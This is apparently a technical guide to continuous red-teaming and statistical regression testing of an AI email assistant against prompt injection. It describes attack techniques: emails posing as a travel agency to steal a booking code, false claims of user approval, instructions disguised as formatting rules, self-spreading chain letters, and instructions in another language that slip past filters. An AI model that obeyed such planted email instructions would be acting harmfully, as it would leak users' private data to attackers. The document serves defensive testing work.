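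The nightly search can give some scenarios more time than others. Kato and colleagues tested a system that predicts the days on which a software project has introduced a vulnerability and adds extra fuzzing for those days. In a simulation with 968 vulnerabilities, their best strategy needed about 92 extra fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, compared with 172 for a simple rule that made no predictions. The most useful predictor was a measure of how well the tests covered the changed code. An assistant's developer has no such measure for the model, but can still spend most of the night testing the send tool after someone changes it that day.

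The first few weeks of nightly testing will probably produce the most findings. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* found that many bugs predated continuous fuzzing, so projects detected a lot of them early. Later findings can also come in bursts. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and found quiet periods interrupted by large spikes. A team should therefore set aside time for a backlog when it starts.

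One named person should be responsible for the nightly run, because automated tests can stop working unnoticed. *Keeping Fuzzers on Duty* (2026) describes 29 repairs to projects whose fuzzing programs would not build. Three had been broken for 449 to 510 days, and two had never built. In 19 of the 29 cases, the fault was in the project's fuzzing setup rather than its code.

A broken test of an assistant can be even harder to notice. If the planted message never reaches the mailbox, every attack fails and the assistant appears secure. The owner can catch this by running one old attack each night against an old version known to be vulnerable. If that attack stops working, the fault is probably in the test system.

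### New checkpoints and releases

Each new checkpoint should first pass the regression suite, which takes little compute and eliminates the worst candidates. It also needs a new search for attacks, because it may resist the wording of past attacks and still be vulnerable to close variations, as the comparison between CART and static replay suggests.

The developer then attacks the remaining candidates with methods that adapt to them. With 20 scenarios, two methods and 3,000 queries for each combination, this takes 120,000 runs, or 50 hours on the equipment described above. Tree search needed about 3,000 queries per scenario against an undefended Gemini 2.0, but a well-defended model may need many more. A company with a trained attacker should use it here too. The developer should keep the results of the same search on the previous checkpoint for comparison. If the new checkpoint is easier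 to attack, it goes back to the training team.

Before a release, the team freezes the whole product, including the model, prompt, tools, filters and permissions, because a weakness may appear only in that combination. It then repeats the automated tests on the frozen version and gives people a week or two to attack it. They mainly look for scenarios that nobody has written a test for yet, such as an attacker who puts half of an instruction in an email and the other half in its attachment.

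Human testers should also be able to report a vague concern, as when some OpenAI testers felt that the new GPT-4o was slightly off. The person responsible for the release should have to answer each one in writing. If somebody changes a frozen part during this period, the affected tests start again.

### After release

Tests on the live product check that the released version is the one the team tested and that the right filters are switched on. The team can do this by replaying the regression suite daily from a test account. The account must contain only invented mail, and the tests can send messages only to addresses the company controls.

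The developer also needs to watch real use, where people and attackers do things that the test scenarios didn't cover. For an email product this raises privacy problems, so people should read only runs from users who have agreed to it. Random samples reveal common faults, such as summaries that leave out the most important message, but seldom reveal rare ones. If one run in 10,000 leaks something, a sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including a leak. Code can check every run, for example by flagging messages to an address that the user has neither mentioned nor written to before.

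The on-call engineer needs a quick way to limit the damage, because restoring an earlier model can take a day, as it did with GPT-4o. The mail assistant should have a switch that makes every outgoing message wait for the user's approval. The engineer can turn it on immediately and investigate afterwards.

### Turning an attack into a regression test

Suppose the nightly search finds a 14-sentence message, supposedly from a travel agency, that steals Nora's booking code in 12 of 20 runs. A second oracle has confirmed the thefts. The tester turns the attack into a regression test as follows:

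1. **Shorten it.** The tester deletes one sentence, runs the attack 20 times and restores the sentence if the success rate clearly drops. Trying all 14 sentences takes 280 runs, or about seven minutes. Here five sentences remain, and they work in 11 of 20 runs.
2. **Fix the scenario.** The test always uses the same task, messages and tools. Only the booking code is new each time.
3. **Record the versions and settings.** Without these, nobody can tell later whether a different result comes from the model, the prompt or the judge.
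4. **Check that the test works.** It should fail on the version in which the attack was found and pass on the repaired one.
5. **Add variants.** Some are the same trick in other words or languages. Others are harmless messages that look similar, such as one from Nora's real travel agency, which Nora tells the assistant to answer. A fix that makes the assistant ignore all travel agencies will fail this one.
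6. **Decide whether training may use it.** The team reserves some tests for measurement only.

The record might look like this:

```
test:         mail-017, "travel agency"
technique:    message poses as a company the user deals with
found:        14 October, tree search
version:      checkpoint 8, prompt 41, tools 12, filters 6, permissions 3
settings:     temperature 1.0, at most 20 tool calls
oracle:       code check 3: attacker's address and booking code together
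before fix:   11 thefts in 20 runs
after fix:    0 thefts in 50 runs
training:     held out
```

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. The tester should also keep the full log of each run. Qi and colleagues count versioned logs among the core components of an agent because the logs let people reproduce and examine what the agent did.

A short attack shows more clearly what made it work, but shortening can go too far. In the survey by Wolff and colleagues, 38 of the 44 practitioners considered it very important to be able to read and interpret a generated test, and minimal length mattered less. For the mail assistant, the tester should stop shortening while the message still looks like an email. The tester should also keep the original in the fuzzer's corpus, since a later model might resist the short version but not the long one.

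The tests that measure a model's resistance to attacks have to be separate from its training data, because the model can learn to recognise the attacks it trains on. If it then passes tests that use the same attacks, nobody can tell whether it would resist a new one. The team should hold out whole techniques, since a reworded training example is barely a new test. For instance, the team could train the model on messages from fake companies and reserve messages from fake colleagues for testing. People who prepare training data should not have access to the reserved tests.

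### When to retire a test

A suite that only grows will eventually exceed its ten minutes. ClusterFuzzLite has a similar problem with its corpus, and Google recommends pruning it daily by removing inputs that add no code coverage. Coverage says little about a language model, so the mail assistant's developer has to use other criteria:

- A test no longer applies if the product has lost the tool it attacks, or the company has changed its rule about what counts as a failure.
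- Two tests may duplicate each other if they use the same technique on the same tool and have always passed and failed together. The short check then needs only one of them.
- If a test has not failed on any version for six months, it can move from the short check to the nightly run, and later to the tests for new checkpoints.
- A reserved test that has found its way into the training data no longer measures how well the model handles new attacks. The team should replace it.

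Retired attacks should stay in the corpus as seeds, because a fuzzer can still make working attacks from them, as GPTFuzzer did.

Inconsistent results alone don't justify retiring a test of an AI assistant. If a test fails in one run out of ten, the attack it uses usually does work about that often. In conventional software, programmers often switch off tests that give inconsistent results on the same code, because the test itself may be faulty.

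### When the supplier changes the model

An assistant built on another firm's model may start behaving differently even though the company that built it has changed nothing. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The share of a set of sensitive questions that it answered directly fell from 21% to 5%, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. When the researchers added a well-known role-play jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June.

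A company that moved from one GPT-4 version to the other would have gained some protection and lost accuracy on at least one task. Differences between more recent versions can be just as large. GPT-5.6 resists nearly all attempts at one kind of direct injection that usually worked on GPT-5.1. Even such an improvement requires new tests, because a filter or strict system prompt added to protect the old model may make the new one refuse ordinary requests.

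Suppliers often offer a model under two kinds of name, one for a fixed version and one that always points to the latest. The mail assistant should use a fixed version and record its name in the log of every run. The company can then test a new version as it would a new checkpoint, with the full set of adaptive attacks. It should start as soon as the supplier offers the new version, since suppliers eventually withdraw old ones, on dates that may not suit the company.

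A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays fixed, because the supplier may change its filters or the software that runs the model. The daily replay is the main protection against this. It needs to include ordinary tasks as well as attacks, because a stricter filter could lower both the attack success rate and the number of summaries Nora receives. Companies that train their own models need the replay too, but they can usually look up what changed.

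### garak, PyRIT and promptfoo

Developers don't have to write all of this software themselves. Three widely used open-source tools automate different parts of the work.

| | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it automates | Sends a large library of known attacks and checks the answers with matching detectors | Provides parts for sending, rewriting and scoring attacks, including conversations of many turns | Writes attacks for a particular application, delivers them in chosen ways and grades the answers |
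| What it leaves to the user | Choosing the attacks; testing the product's own rules and tools | Choosing the goals and scoring rules, and combining the parts in Python | Describing the application, choosing the types of attack and checking the grades |
| Where it fits best | A first check of a new model | A red team's own scenarios | Regular tests of a finished assistant |
| Who develops it | NVIDIA | Microsoft | The promptfoo team, which is joining OpenAI |

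Other companies also build garak into their products. Red Hat includes it as a preview feature in its AI platform, where a single command from a pipeline can generate test data, run the attacks and evaluate the filters.

OpenAI agreed to buy promptfoo in March 2026, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026), and plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the tool's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promise to maintain the open-source version and keep supporting models from many providers. A company that uses promptfoo to choose between OpenAI's models and a competitor's should still check a sample of the grades itself, because OpenAI is set to own the tool.

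A small trial by the security firm NVISO, described in *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, shows why the grades need checking. Promptfoo attacked a deliberately vulnerable chatbot that could look up the weather, fetch documents and send mail. Ordinary users were supposed to have access only to the weather, but the model alone enforced this limit. The tool reported that 93.33% of the tests had passed. A manual review found another failure, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. These percentages fit a set of 15 tests, in which case promptfoo's grader had caught only one of the two failures.

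NVISO then repeated the tests with a strategy that revises each attack after it fails, and more attacks succeeded. It reports a figure of 73.3%, apparently the share of tests passed, which would mean that four of 15 failed. Fifteen tests are too few to show how much the strategy helped.

The company has to build the sandbox, supply invented messages and write the check for whether the booking code reached the attacker's address, because none of the three tools includes Nora's mailbox. It can then use promptfoo or PyRIT to produce attacks and run them from the system that starts its other automatic tests.

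### The complete schedule for the mail assistant

The schedule below assumes the same 20 simultaneous runs of 30 seconds each. The numbers are starting points for the company to adjust once it knows how often its tests fail by chance. A company with two or three employees could begin with the short check and the daily replay, since both use the same 60 tests.

| Stage and trigger | Time limit | Tests and number of runs | Owner | If a test fails |
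|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the prompt, a tool, a filter or a permission | 10 minutes | 40 past attacks and 20 ordinary tasks, 5 runs each: 300 runs | Whoever made the change | The change waits until its author has fixed it or shown that the old version fails equally often |
| Every night | 8 hours | The same 60 tests, 50 runs each, and 16,200 runs of fuzzing | A named test engineer | The engineer confirms the attack, opens a report and adds a regression test; if the day's change caused it, its author undoes the change |
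| A new checkpoint, or a new version from the supplier | 3 days | The 60 tests, then two adaptive methods on 20 scenarios: about 120,000 runs | The head of red-teaming | The company keeps the old model while its own trainers or the supplier work on the problem, or while it adds other protection |
| A planned release, with all parts frozen | 2 weeks | All automated tests again, and six people attacking the product for five days | The release manager, who did not build the product | The release waits for a fix or a written decision |
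| Every day after release | 10 minutes for the replay; continuous for the check on sent mail | 300 replayed runs, a check of every message sent, and 200 runs a week from consenting users | The engineer on call | The engineer makes all outgoing mail wait for approval or restores the previous version, then investigates |

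## Setting pass and fail rules when answers vary

The schedule sets the number of runs for each stage, but the company still has to decide which results should stop a change or a release. An agent's answers and tool calls can differ between runs of the same test, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, so a pass rule has to depend on how often a failure happens.

### Why a clean sheet is a bad rule

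The mail assistant's ten-minute check runs 40 past attacks five times each, for 200 runs in total. Suppose the company has repaired all 40 flaws, but each attack still works 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 runs is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. A rule that fails the check after any successful attack would therefore block about 87% of harmless changes, and programmers would soon get used to rerunning the check until it passed. A single pass is equally weak evidence, because an attack that works only occasionally will usually fail when tried once.

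A better rule for the short check is to stop a change if any one attack works at least twice in its five runs. If each of the 40 attacks has a 1% success rate, the rule would stop a change in about 4% of checks. If the travel-agency attack returned at its old success rate of 11 in 20, the rule would catch it 87% of the time.

The same rule would have only an 8% chance of catching an attack that works one time in ten. In the nightly run, with 50 runs per attack, a threshold of four successes would catch it on 75% of nights. If 40 attacks each worked 1% of the time, at least one would reach that threshold on about 6% of nights.

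These rules decide only whether to hold up a change, and the engineer should still record any confirmed theft of the booking code.

### What zero failures prove

After the repair, the travel-agency attack stole nothing in 50 runs, but it might still work occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

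```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n
```

For 50 clean runs, the upper bound on the attack's success rate is about 6%, or one in 17. The repair clearly helped, because the attack used to work more than half the time. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.05%, the company needs about 6,000 clean runs, which take two and a half hours on its equipment. If one run fails, it needs about 9,500 runs in total.

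Published upper limits are sometimes slightly higher than 3/n. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) reports no harmful releases in 4,000 simulated trials and gives an upper limit of 0.092%, while 3/n gives 0.075%. The paper's limit is higher because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

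The bound applies only to what the company tested, so 6,000 runs of one message don't establish a bound for a different message. It also holds only if the runs are independent. If they all use the same 20 mailboxes, a weakness that depends on an unusual mailbox may never appear.

### How many runs a comparison needs

It takes many more runs to tell whether a new version is worse than the old one. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs per version is roughly:

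```
n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
```

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Telling 2% from 4% takes about 1,140 runs per version, or almost an hour for both versions. With the 200 attack runs in the short check, the company could reliably detect only a rise from 2% to about 8% or more.

Running both versions on the same scenarios can reduce these numbers. Some mailboxes are easier to steal from than others, and if each version is tested on a different set, one may happen to get the easier ones. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) give each prompt a score of 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. If both versions give the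 same final answer, the score is 0 and nobody has to label the answer.

The gain from pairing depends on how often the two versions fail on the same scenarios:

```
variance(new − old) = variance(new) + variance(old) − 2 × covariance(new, old)
```

If the old version fails on 2% of scenarios, the new one on 4%, and both on the same 1.5%, a paired comparison needs about 580 scenarios instead of 1,140. Typically, 15 of those scenarios would fail only on the new version and 3 only on the old. If the versions were equally good, each of these 18 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. Pairing doesn't reduce the number of scenarios needed if failures occur at random regardless of the scenario, because the covariance between the two versions' results is then zero.

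### Who has to prove what

Suppose the company will accept a rise of up to one percentage point in the attack success rate (ASR). It could block a new version only if the tests show a larger rise, or release it only if the tests rule out a larger rise.

With few runs, a version can pass the first of these gates and fail the second. If attacks succeed in 10 of 500 runs on the old version and 11 of 500 on the new one, the measured rise is 0.2 percentage points, but the true rise could plausibly be as high as 1.7. The new version then passes only the first gate. With 40 and 44 successes in 2,000 runs each, the highest plausible rise falls to just under one point, and the new version passes both.

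The first gate is seriously flawed because a developer can pass it more easily by testing less. Zhang, Wu and Qian give an example with noisy tests, in which a new version's average score is 0.20 lower, four times the permitted drop. A gate that blocks a release only on proof of harm lets this version through 56% of the time. A gate that requires proof of safety, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test, lets it through less than 0.1% of the time.

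However, proving safety takes a lot of data. The same researchers tried their gate on small models that recognise handwritten digits, with about 36 test images per digit. The gate kept the old model in all ten runs, including five in which further training had improved average accuracy. Most of their other evidence comes from simulations, so it is unclear how often a large assistant could pass such a gate on a realistic budget.

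A gate can also have a third verdict for when there is too little evidence to decide. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression testing of language-model agents, uses pass, fail and inconclusive. If an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true success rate is probably between 79% and 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the lower limit rises to just over 85% and the agent passes.

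Bhardwaj's rule for comparing two versions is weaker. The new version passes if the test finds no significant drop and has enough runs to be likely to detect a drop of a chosen size. This prevents a version from passing because of too few runs, but at the paper's usual settings the test still has a 10% chance of missing a drop of that size.

### Stopping early

A fixed number of runs is wasteful when the result is clear after the first few. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, keeps a running score and stops when the score crosses one of two limits.

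Suppose the company wants to know whether a new version still completes 90% of ordinary tasks or has dropped to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. Each failed task adds 0.69 to the score, and each completed task subtracts 0.12. At 2.89 the test stops and reports a drop, and at −2.25 it stops and reports that all is well. Five failures in a row are enough for the first verdict and 20 completed tasks in a row for the second. On average the test takes about 54 runs whichever rate is true, compared with about 100 for a fixed test. (Bhardwaj gives 52 or 34 for the same example, but the paper's own formulas give about 54 in both cases.)

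In Bhardwaj's experiments, with four models and three kinds of agent, this test needed 22 runs where the fixed test used 100, or 78% fewer. That is close to the best possible case. The agents succeeded in every run, so the score moved straight to the lower limit and the test always stopped at the same point. Since there was no drop in the success rate to detect, the experiments show how few runs the test needs to pass a working agent, but not how well it detects a faulty one. They also included no attacks.

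Bhardwaj also compared patterns in the agents' runs, such as the length of each run and the steps the agent took. This method detected changes in behaviour in 86% of cases, though none of those changes had reduced the success rate. The paper's headline saving of 100% comes from analysing stored runs, which cannot reveal a regression in a version that has not run yet.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from early stopping by comparing 1,000 pairs of leading vision-language models and checking the results after each batch of examples. When two models differed by more than two points, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the work. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. In a test of whether a new model beat the current one by at least two points, the method used 63% of the examples on average.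 A new version of an assistant often differs only slightly from the last, so the savings will probably be nearer the lower end.

Early stopping needs a rule designed for it. If an engineer applies an ordinary 5% test after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Arviv and colleagues use Stuart Pocock's method, which sets a stricter threshold for every check, about 1% if there are ten. An engineer who checks only once, at a time chosen beforehand, doesn't need this correction. In *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), two ordinary methods were tested on six simulated models of equal quality, and they made errors only 3.3% and 3.6% of the time at a single planned check.

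Zhou and colleagues use a test that stays valid no matter how often testers check the results. It works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one pound and, before each new label, bets against a claim such as "the new version is no better". If the claim is true, no bet is favourable, so the chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 5%. Reaching 20 pounds is therefore good evidence against the claim. On two sets of real model updates, their method needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

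They also found a drawback in the common practice of having people label mainly the answers a judge is unsure about. A mistake on a confidently judged answer would then count so heavily that the gambler can place only small bets, so the test can take much longer.

### Many categories and many candidates

Testing many scenarios also produces false alarms. If the company tests 20 scenarios separately at the 5% level and nothing has changed, at least one will appear worse 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each scenario to 0.25%. Bhardwaj uses the slightly less strict Holm–Bonferroni version, which compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on.

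This correction makes sense for alarms but weakens a gate that blocks only proven harm. Zhang, Wu and Qian simulated a new version that dropped slightly more than permitted in one category. Such a gate released it 92.7% of the time when the test had one category, and 99.7% of the time when it had 32 categories and used the correction. A gate that required proof of safety in every category released it 2.6% of the time. That gate needed no correction because the bad category had to pass its own test regardless of the others.

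Requiring proof of safety in every category makes safe versions fail more often. A safe version with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent categories has only a 12% chance of passing them all. The company should therefore require proof only for the categories that matter most, such as theft of private data, and do enough runs in each of them.

Trying many candidates on the same tests raises the chance that a harmful one passes by luck. In another simulation, the researchers tested 100 harmful candidates at the 5% level and released any that passed. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates reduced that share to 3.0%. A developer can also compare candidates on one set of scenarios, pick the best, and test only that one on a fresh set. If it fails and the developer repairs it, the next attempt needs new scenarios too, or a plan made in advance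 for repeated attempts.

Small permitted regressions can also add up. If each release may raise the ASR by one point over the last, ten releases could raise it by ten points without failing a gate. Comparing every release with the same earlier version prevents this.

### Repeated attacks

A low success rate per attempt gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

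```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

Even if 6,000 clean runs support a success rate below 0.05%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts could still have up to a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. For the mail assistant, those attempts could be 1,000 messages to Nora or one message to each of 1,000 users. Real attempts may not be independent, since a mail provider might block the sender after the first few.

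The formula works for a single scenario but can be misleading when p is an average over many. Suppose two assistants both have an average ASR of 1%. For the first, every attempt has a 1% chance of success in every scenario, so 100 attempts per scenario would break about 63% of the scenarios. For the second, attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never succeed in the others, so the attacker breaks 1% of the scenarios however many attempts they make.

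Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for these differences. They make a limited number of attempts at each harmful request and fit a beta distribution to the success rates. Then they project the share of requests that will remain unbroken:

```
unbroken after N attempts = unbroken after n attempts × (n / N)^α
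```

The exponent α comes from the fitted distribution. If 60% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 30% will remain unbroken after 1,000. The method's predictions of the ASR at 1,000 attempts, made from 100 attempts, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack in the study was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth. A developer who tests each attack only once may therefore prioritize the one that is less successful over repeated attempts.

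The forecast depends on the shape of the distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied a modified version of the forecast to an attack that succeeded on nearly every try for some requests and never in 100 tries for many others. A single beta distribution could not represent both groups. The fit also applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge that produced the data, so a developer has to repeat it when any of them changes.

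### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare to appear in testing but will occur in a product with millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly by Anthropic researchers, describes how to forecast such failures from the probability that each test query would produce one. Researchers can often calculate this from the model's output probabilities, even if the answer they see is harmless.

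The forecast uses the riskiest queries in the test. The researchers found that each tenfold increase in the number of queries tends to shrink the exponent of the highest failure probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of what it was. If that continues, the probability will be 10^−4.5 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 10^−3.4, or one in 2,400, for the riskiest of 100,000.

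When 900 queries were used to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment were less accurate, and those made from 1,000 queries were wrong by a factor of about 20 on average. This is precise enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, but not to set a fine threshold for release.

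The method has several other limits:

- It fits a line to only the ten highest probabilities, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast.
- It assumes that real queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers breaks that assumption.
- The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, far fewer queries than a popular assistant receives.
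- Without output probabilities, a tester has to sample each query 100 times or more, which is much more expensive.

A developer may also want to see what a rare failure looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods that learn to produce realistic examples. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, in which a tester samples answers until enough failures turn up and then trains the model on them. The baseline needs some failures to start with, so it helps little with a failure that nobody has seen.

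### When two success rates are comparable

An attack success rate of 5% is better than one of 10% only if both measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found well-known comparisons that fail this condition. One study reported that its jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%. The 89% was the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers was harmful, while the 31% was based on a single answer per request. A request that produces a harmful answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries.

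Repeating a request many times can work nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to an old Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge. A developer who reports the best of many attempts should therefore also report the success rate of simple repetition.

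The scenarios have to match too, and they have to test what the developer cares about. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of AI companies, but some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may look unsafe even though it is behaving as intended.

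Using the same judge for both versions helps, but the judge may make different mistakes on each. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

The attacker needs the same method, number of attempts and access to the assistant in both tests, even though an adaptive attacker will write different messages for each version. Yin and colleagues had their trained attacker write ten candidate messages for each test case. A success rate that counts a case when any of the ten works is not comparable with a rate for one message. When the company improves its attacker, it should also run the new one on the old version of the assistant. Shi and colleagues do this at Google DeepMind by continuously running a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

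## Sorting the findings and choosing a fix

A failed test can block a change, but someone still has to find the cause and fix it. Suppose that on the night the search found the travel-agency message, 2,400 of its 16,200 runs succeeded as attacks. The fuzzer keeps successful messages and alters them, so these successes come from only 600 different messages, many of which are variations on the same few tricks.

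### From 2,400 successes to four problems

In the morning the test engineer reruns each message five times. The 3,000 runs take 75 minutes. The overnight results exaggerate how well the messages work, because the search saves messages that succeed, and some succeed by luck. The reruns use the recorded versions and settings, with new booking codes. If a judge rather than code flagged the success, a second oracle has to confirm it.

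Suppose 540 messages succeed again at least once. The other 60 may work only occasionally, so the engineer tries each one 50 more times the next night.

Shortening all 540 messages at 280 runs each, as for the travel-agency message, would take about 63 hours, which is too long. The engineer can save time by deleting half of a message at once for as long as the attack still works. The engineer can also sort the messages roughly by the actions in the log, such as which tool the assistant called and what it sent to whom, and shorten only two or three from each group.

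The engineer then groups the messages by technique:

| Technique | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poses as a company that Nora deals with | 430 | The booking code reaches the attacker |
| States that Nora has already approved the request | 85 | The booking code reaches the attacker |
| Presents an instruction as a formatting rule for summaries | 20 | The summary ends with a rhyme about ducks |
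| Poses as a chain letter | 5 | The assistant forwards the message to everyone in Nora's mailbox |

A group's size is a poor guide to its importance. Here the search found the fake company early and spent most of the night varying it. The five chain letters may well be the most dangerous messages, because every copy can attack another user.

### Why wording is a poor substitute for a crash trace

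Software fuzzers can do most of this grouping automatically. A crashing program usually leaves a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running, with the one that crashed at the top and the one that called it underneath. Services such as ClusterFuzz generally treat two crashes as the same bug if the crashes are of the same kind and their top few functions match. If 300 damaged pictures all crash an image viewer while it reads the colour table, the programmer gets one report. The grouping is sometimes wrong, because one bug can cause crashes in several places and two bugs can crash the same function. But it works even when the pictures look very different, and the programmer can use the stack trace to see where to start.

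A language model leaves no comparable trace, and grouping attacks by their wording can separate attacks that belong together. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Zenity showed attacks on AI browsers that used Hebrew instructions to get past English-language filters, according to Antipov's *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (2026). A program that compares words would put a Hebrew message and its English translation in different groups.

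It can also group attacks that work differently. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes research in which a barely noticeable change of wording completely altered the role a model assigned to a piece of text. Two nearly identical messages may therefore succeed for different reasons, or one may succeed and the other fail.

The record of tool calls is the closest thing to a stack trace, but it shows only what the assistant did. The shortened messages help explain why. If the travel-agency attack stops working when the engineer deletes the sentence about the agency, the disguise probably matters. A language model can suggest which attack technique each message uses, and a person can check a sample. PIPETTE, by He and colleagues, automates this kind of grouping.

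The engineer can check the groups later by trying a fix. Attacks that stop working after the same change can share a report, even if nobody fully understands them. If a fix stops only half the attacks in a group, the engineer should split the group.

### How published scales rate severity

The team now has four problems and must decide which to fix first. Several organisations have published severity scales for AI flaws, but the scales rate different things.

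Microsoft bases its severity ratings mainly on what an attacker gains and what the victim has to do, but it also considers how easy the attack is. A prompt injection is Critical if it steals another user's data or takes privileged actions on their behalf without any user interaction. If the victim has to click something, it is Important. Microsoft separately assesses attacks that only influence the model's output, treating them as content issues.

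In July 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. It scores how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is level 0, whatever its other scores are.

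A rating on this scale can go out of date. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library. The draft assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. It rates 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. Ratings for the mail assistant can change too, so the team should review them whenever the assistant gets a new tool.

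OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has a draft severity scale for flaws in AI agents. It starts from CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws, and adds ten factors that can make a flaw worse in an agent. The final score also depends on threats and existing protections, according to the security company Spektion. 0DIN, a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI models, rates prompt injection anywhere from low to high, so the reviewer has to judge each case.

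Companies can rate the same attack differently. Zenity also attacked Anthropic's Claude extension for the Chrome browser, using an email with hidden instructions. If the user merely asked for a summary of recent mail, the attacker could copy the inbox and share every file in the user's Google Drive. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the findings were classified as "informative", which bug-reporting programmes generally use for reports that need no immediate fix. The same attack would probably count as Critical under Microsoft's table.

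### Rating the travel-agency attack

None of these scales fits the mail assistant exactly, so its developer could use four simple questions:

| Question | Travel-agency attack | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm does it do? | A stranger gets a booking code and might cancel Nora's trip | Medium |
| How easy is it? | It takes one email and works about half the time | High |
| How many people can it reach? | Anyone whose address the attacker knows and who asks for a summary | High |
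| Can anybody undo it? | Nobody can recall the email, but the airline can issue a new code | Partly |

Adding up numbers for the four answers would treat the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high, so the total would look more precise than it is. OWASP's document includes a caveat about this problem. A simple rule is enough. The team rates the harm, raises that rating one level if the attack is both easy and far-reaching, and raises it another level if nobody can undo the damage.

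This makes the travel-agency attack High. If the chain letter is as easy to use, it becomes Critical, because it reaches more people with each copy and nobody can take the copies back. The duck rhyme goes from Low to Medium, which seems reasonable because someone who can add a rhyme to a summary could probably add a false appointment.

### Finding the cause and an owner

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a method called source-sink analysis. The source is the attacker's way of influencing the agent, and the sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. In the travel-agency attack, the source is the text of an email and the sink is a tool that can send email to any address. Blocking either would stop the theft, but the assistant can't summarise emails without reading them.

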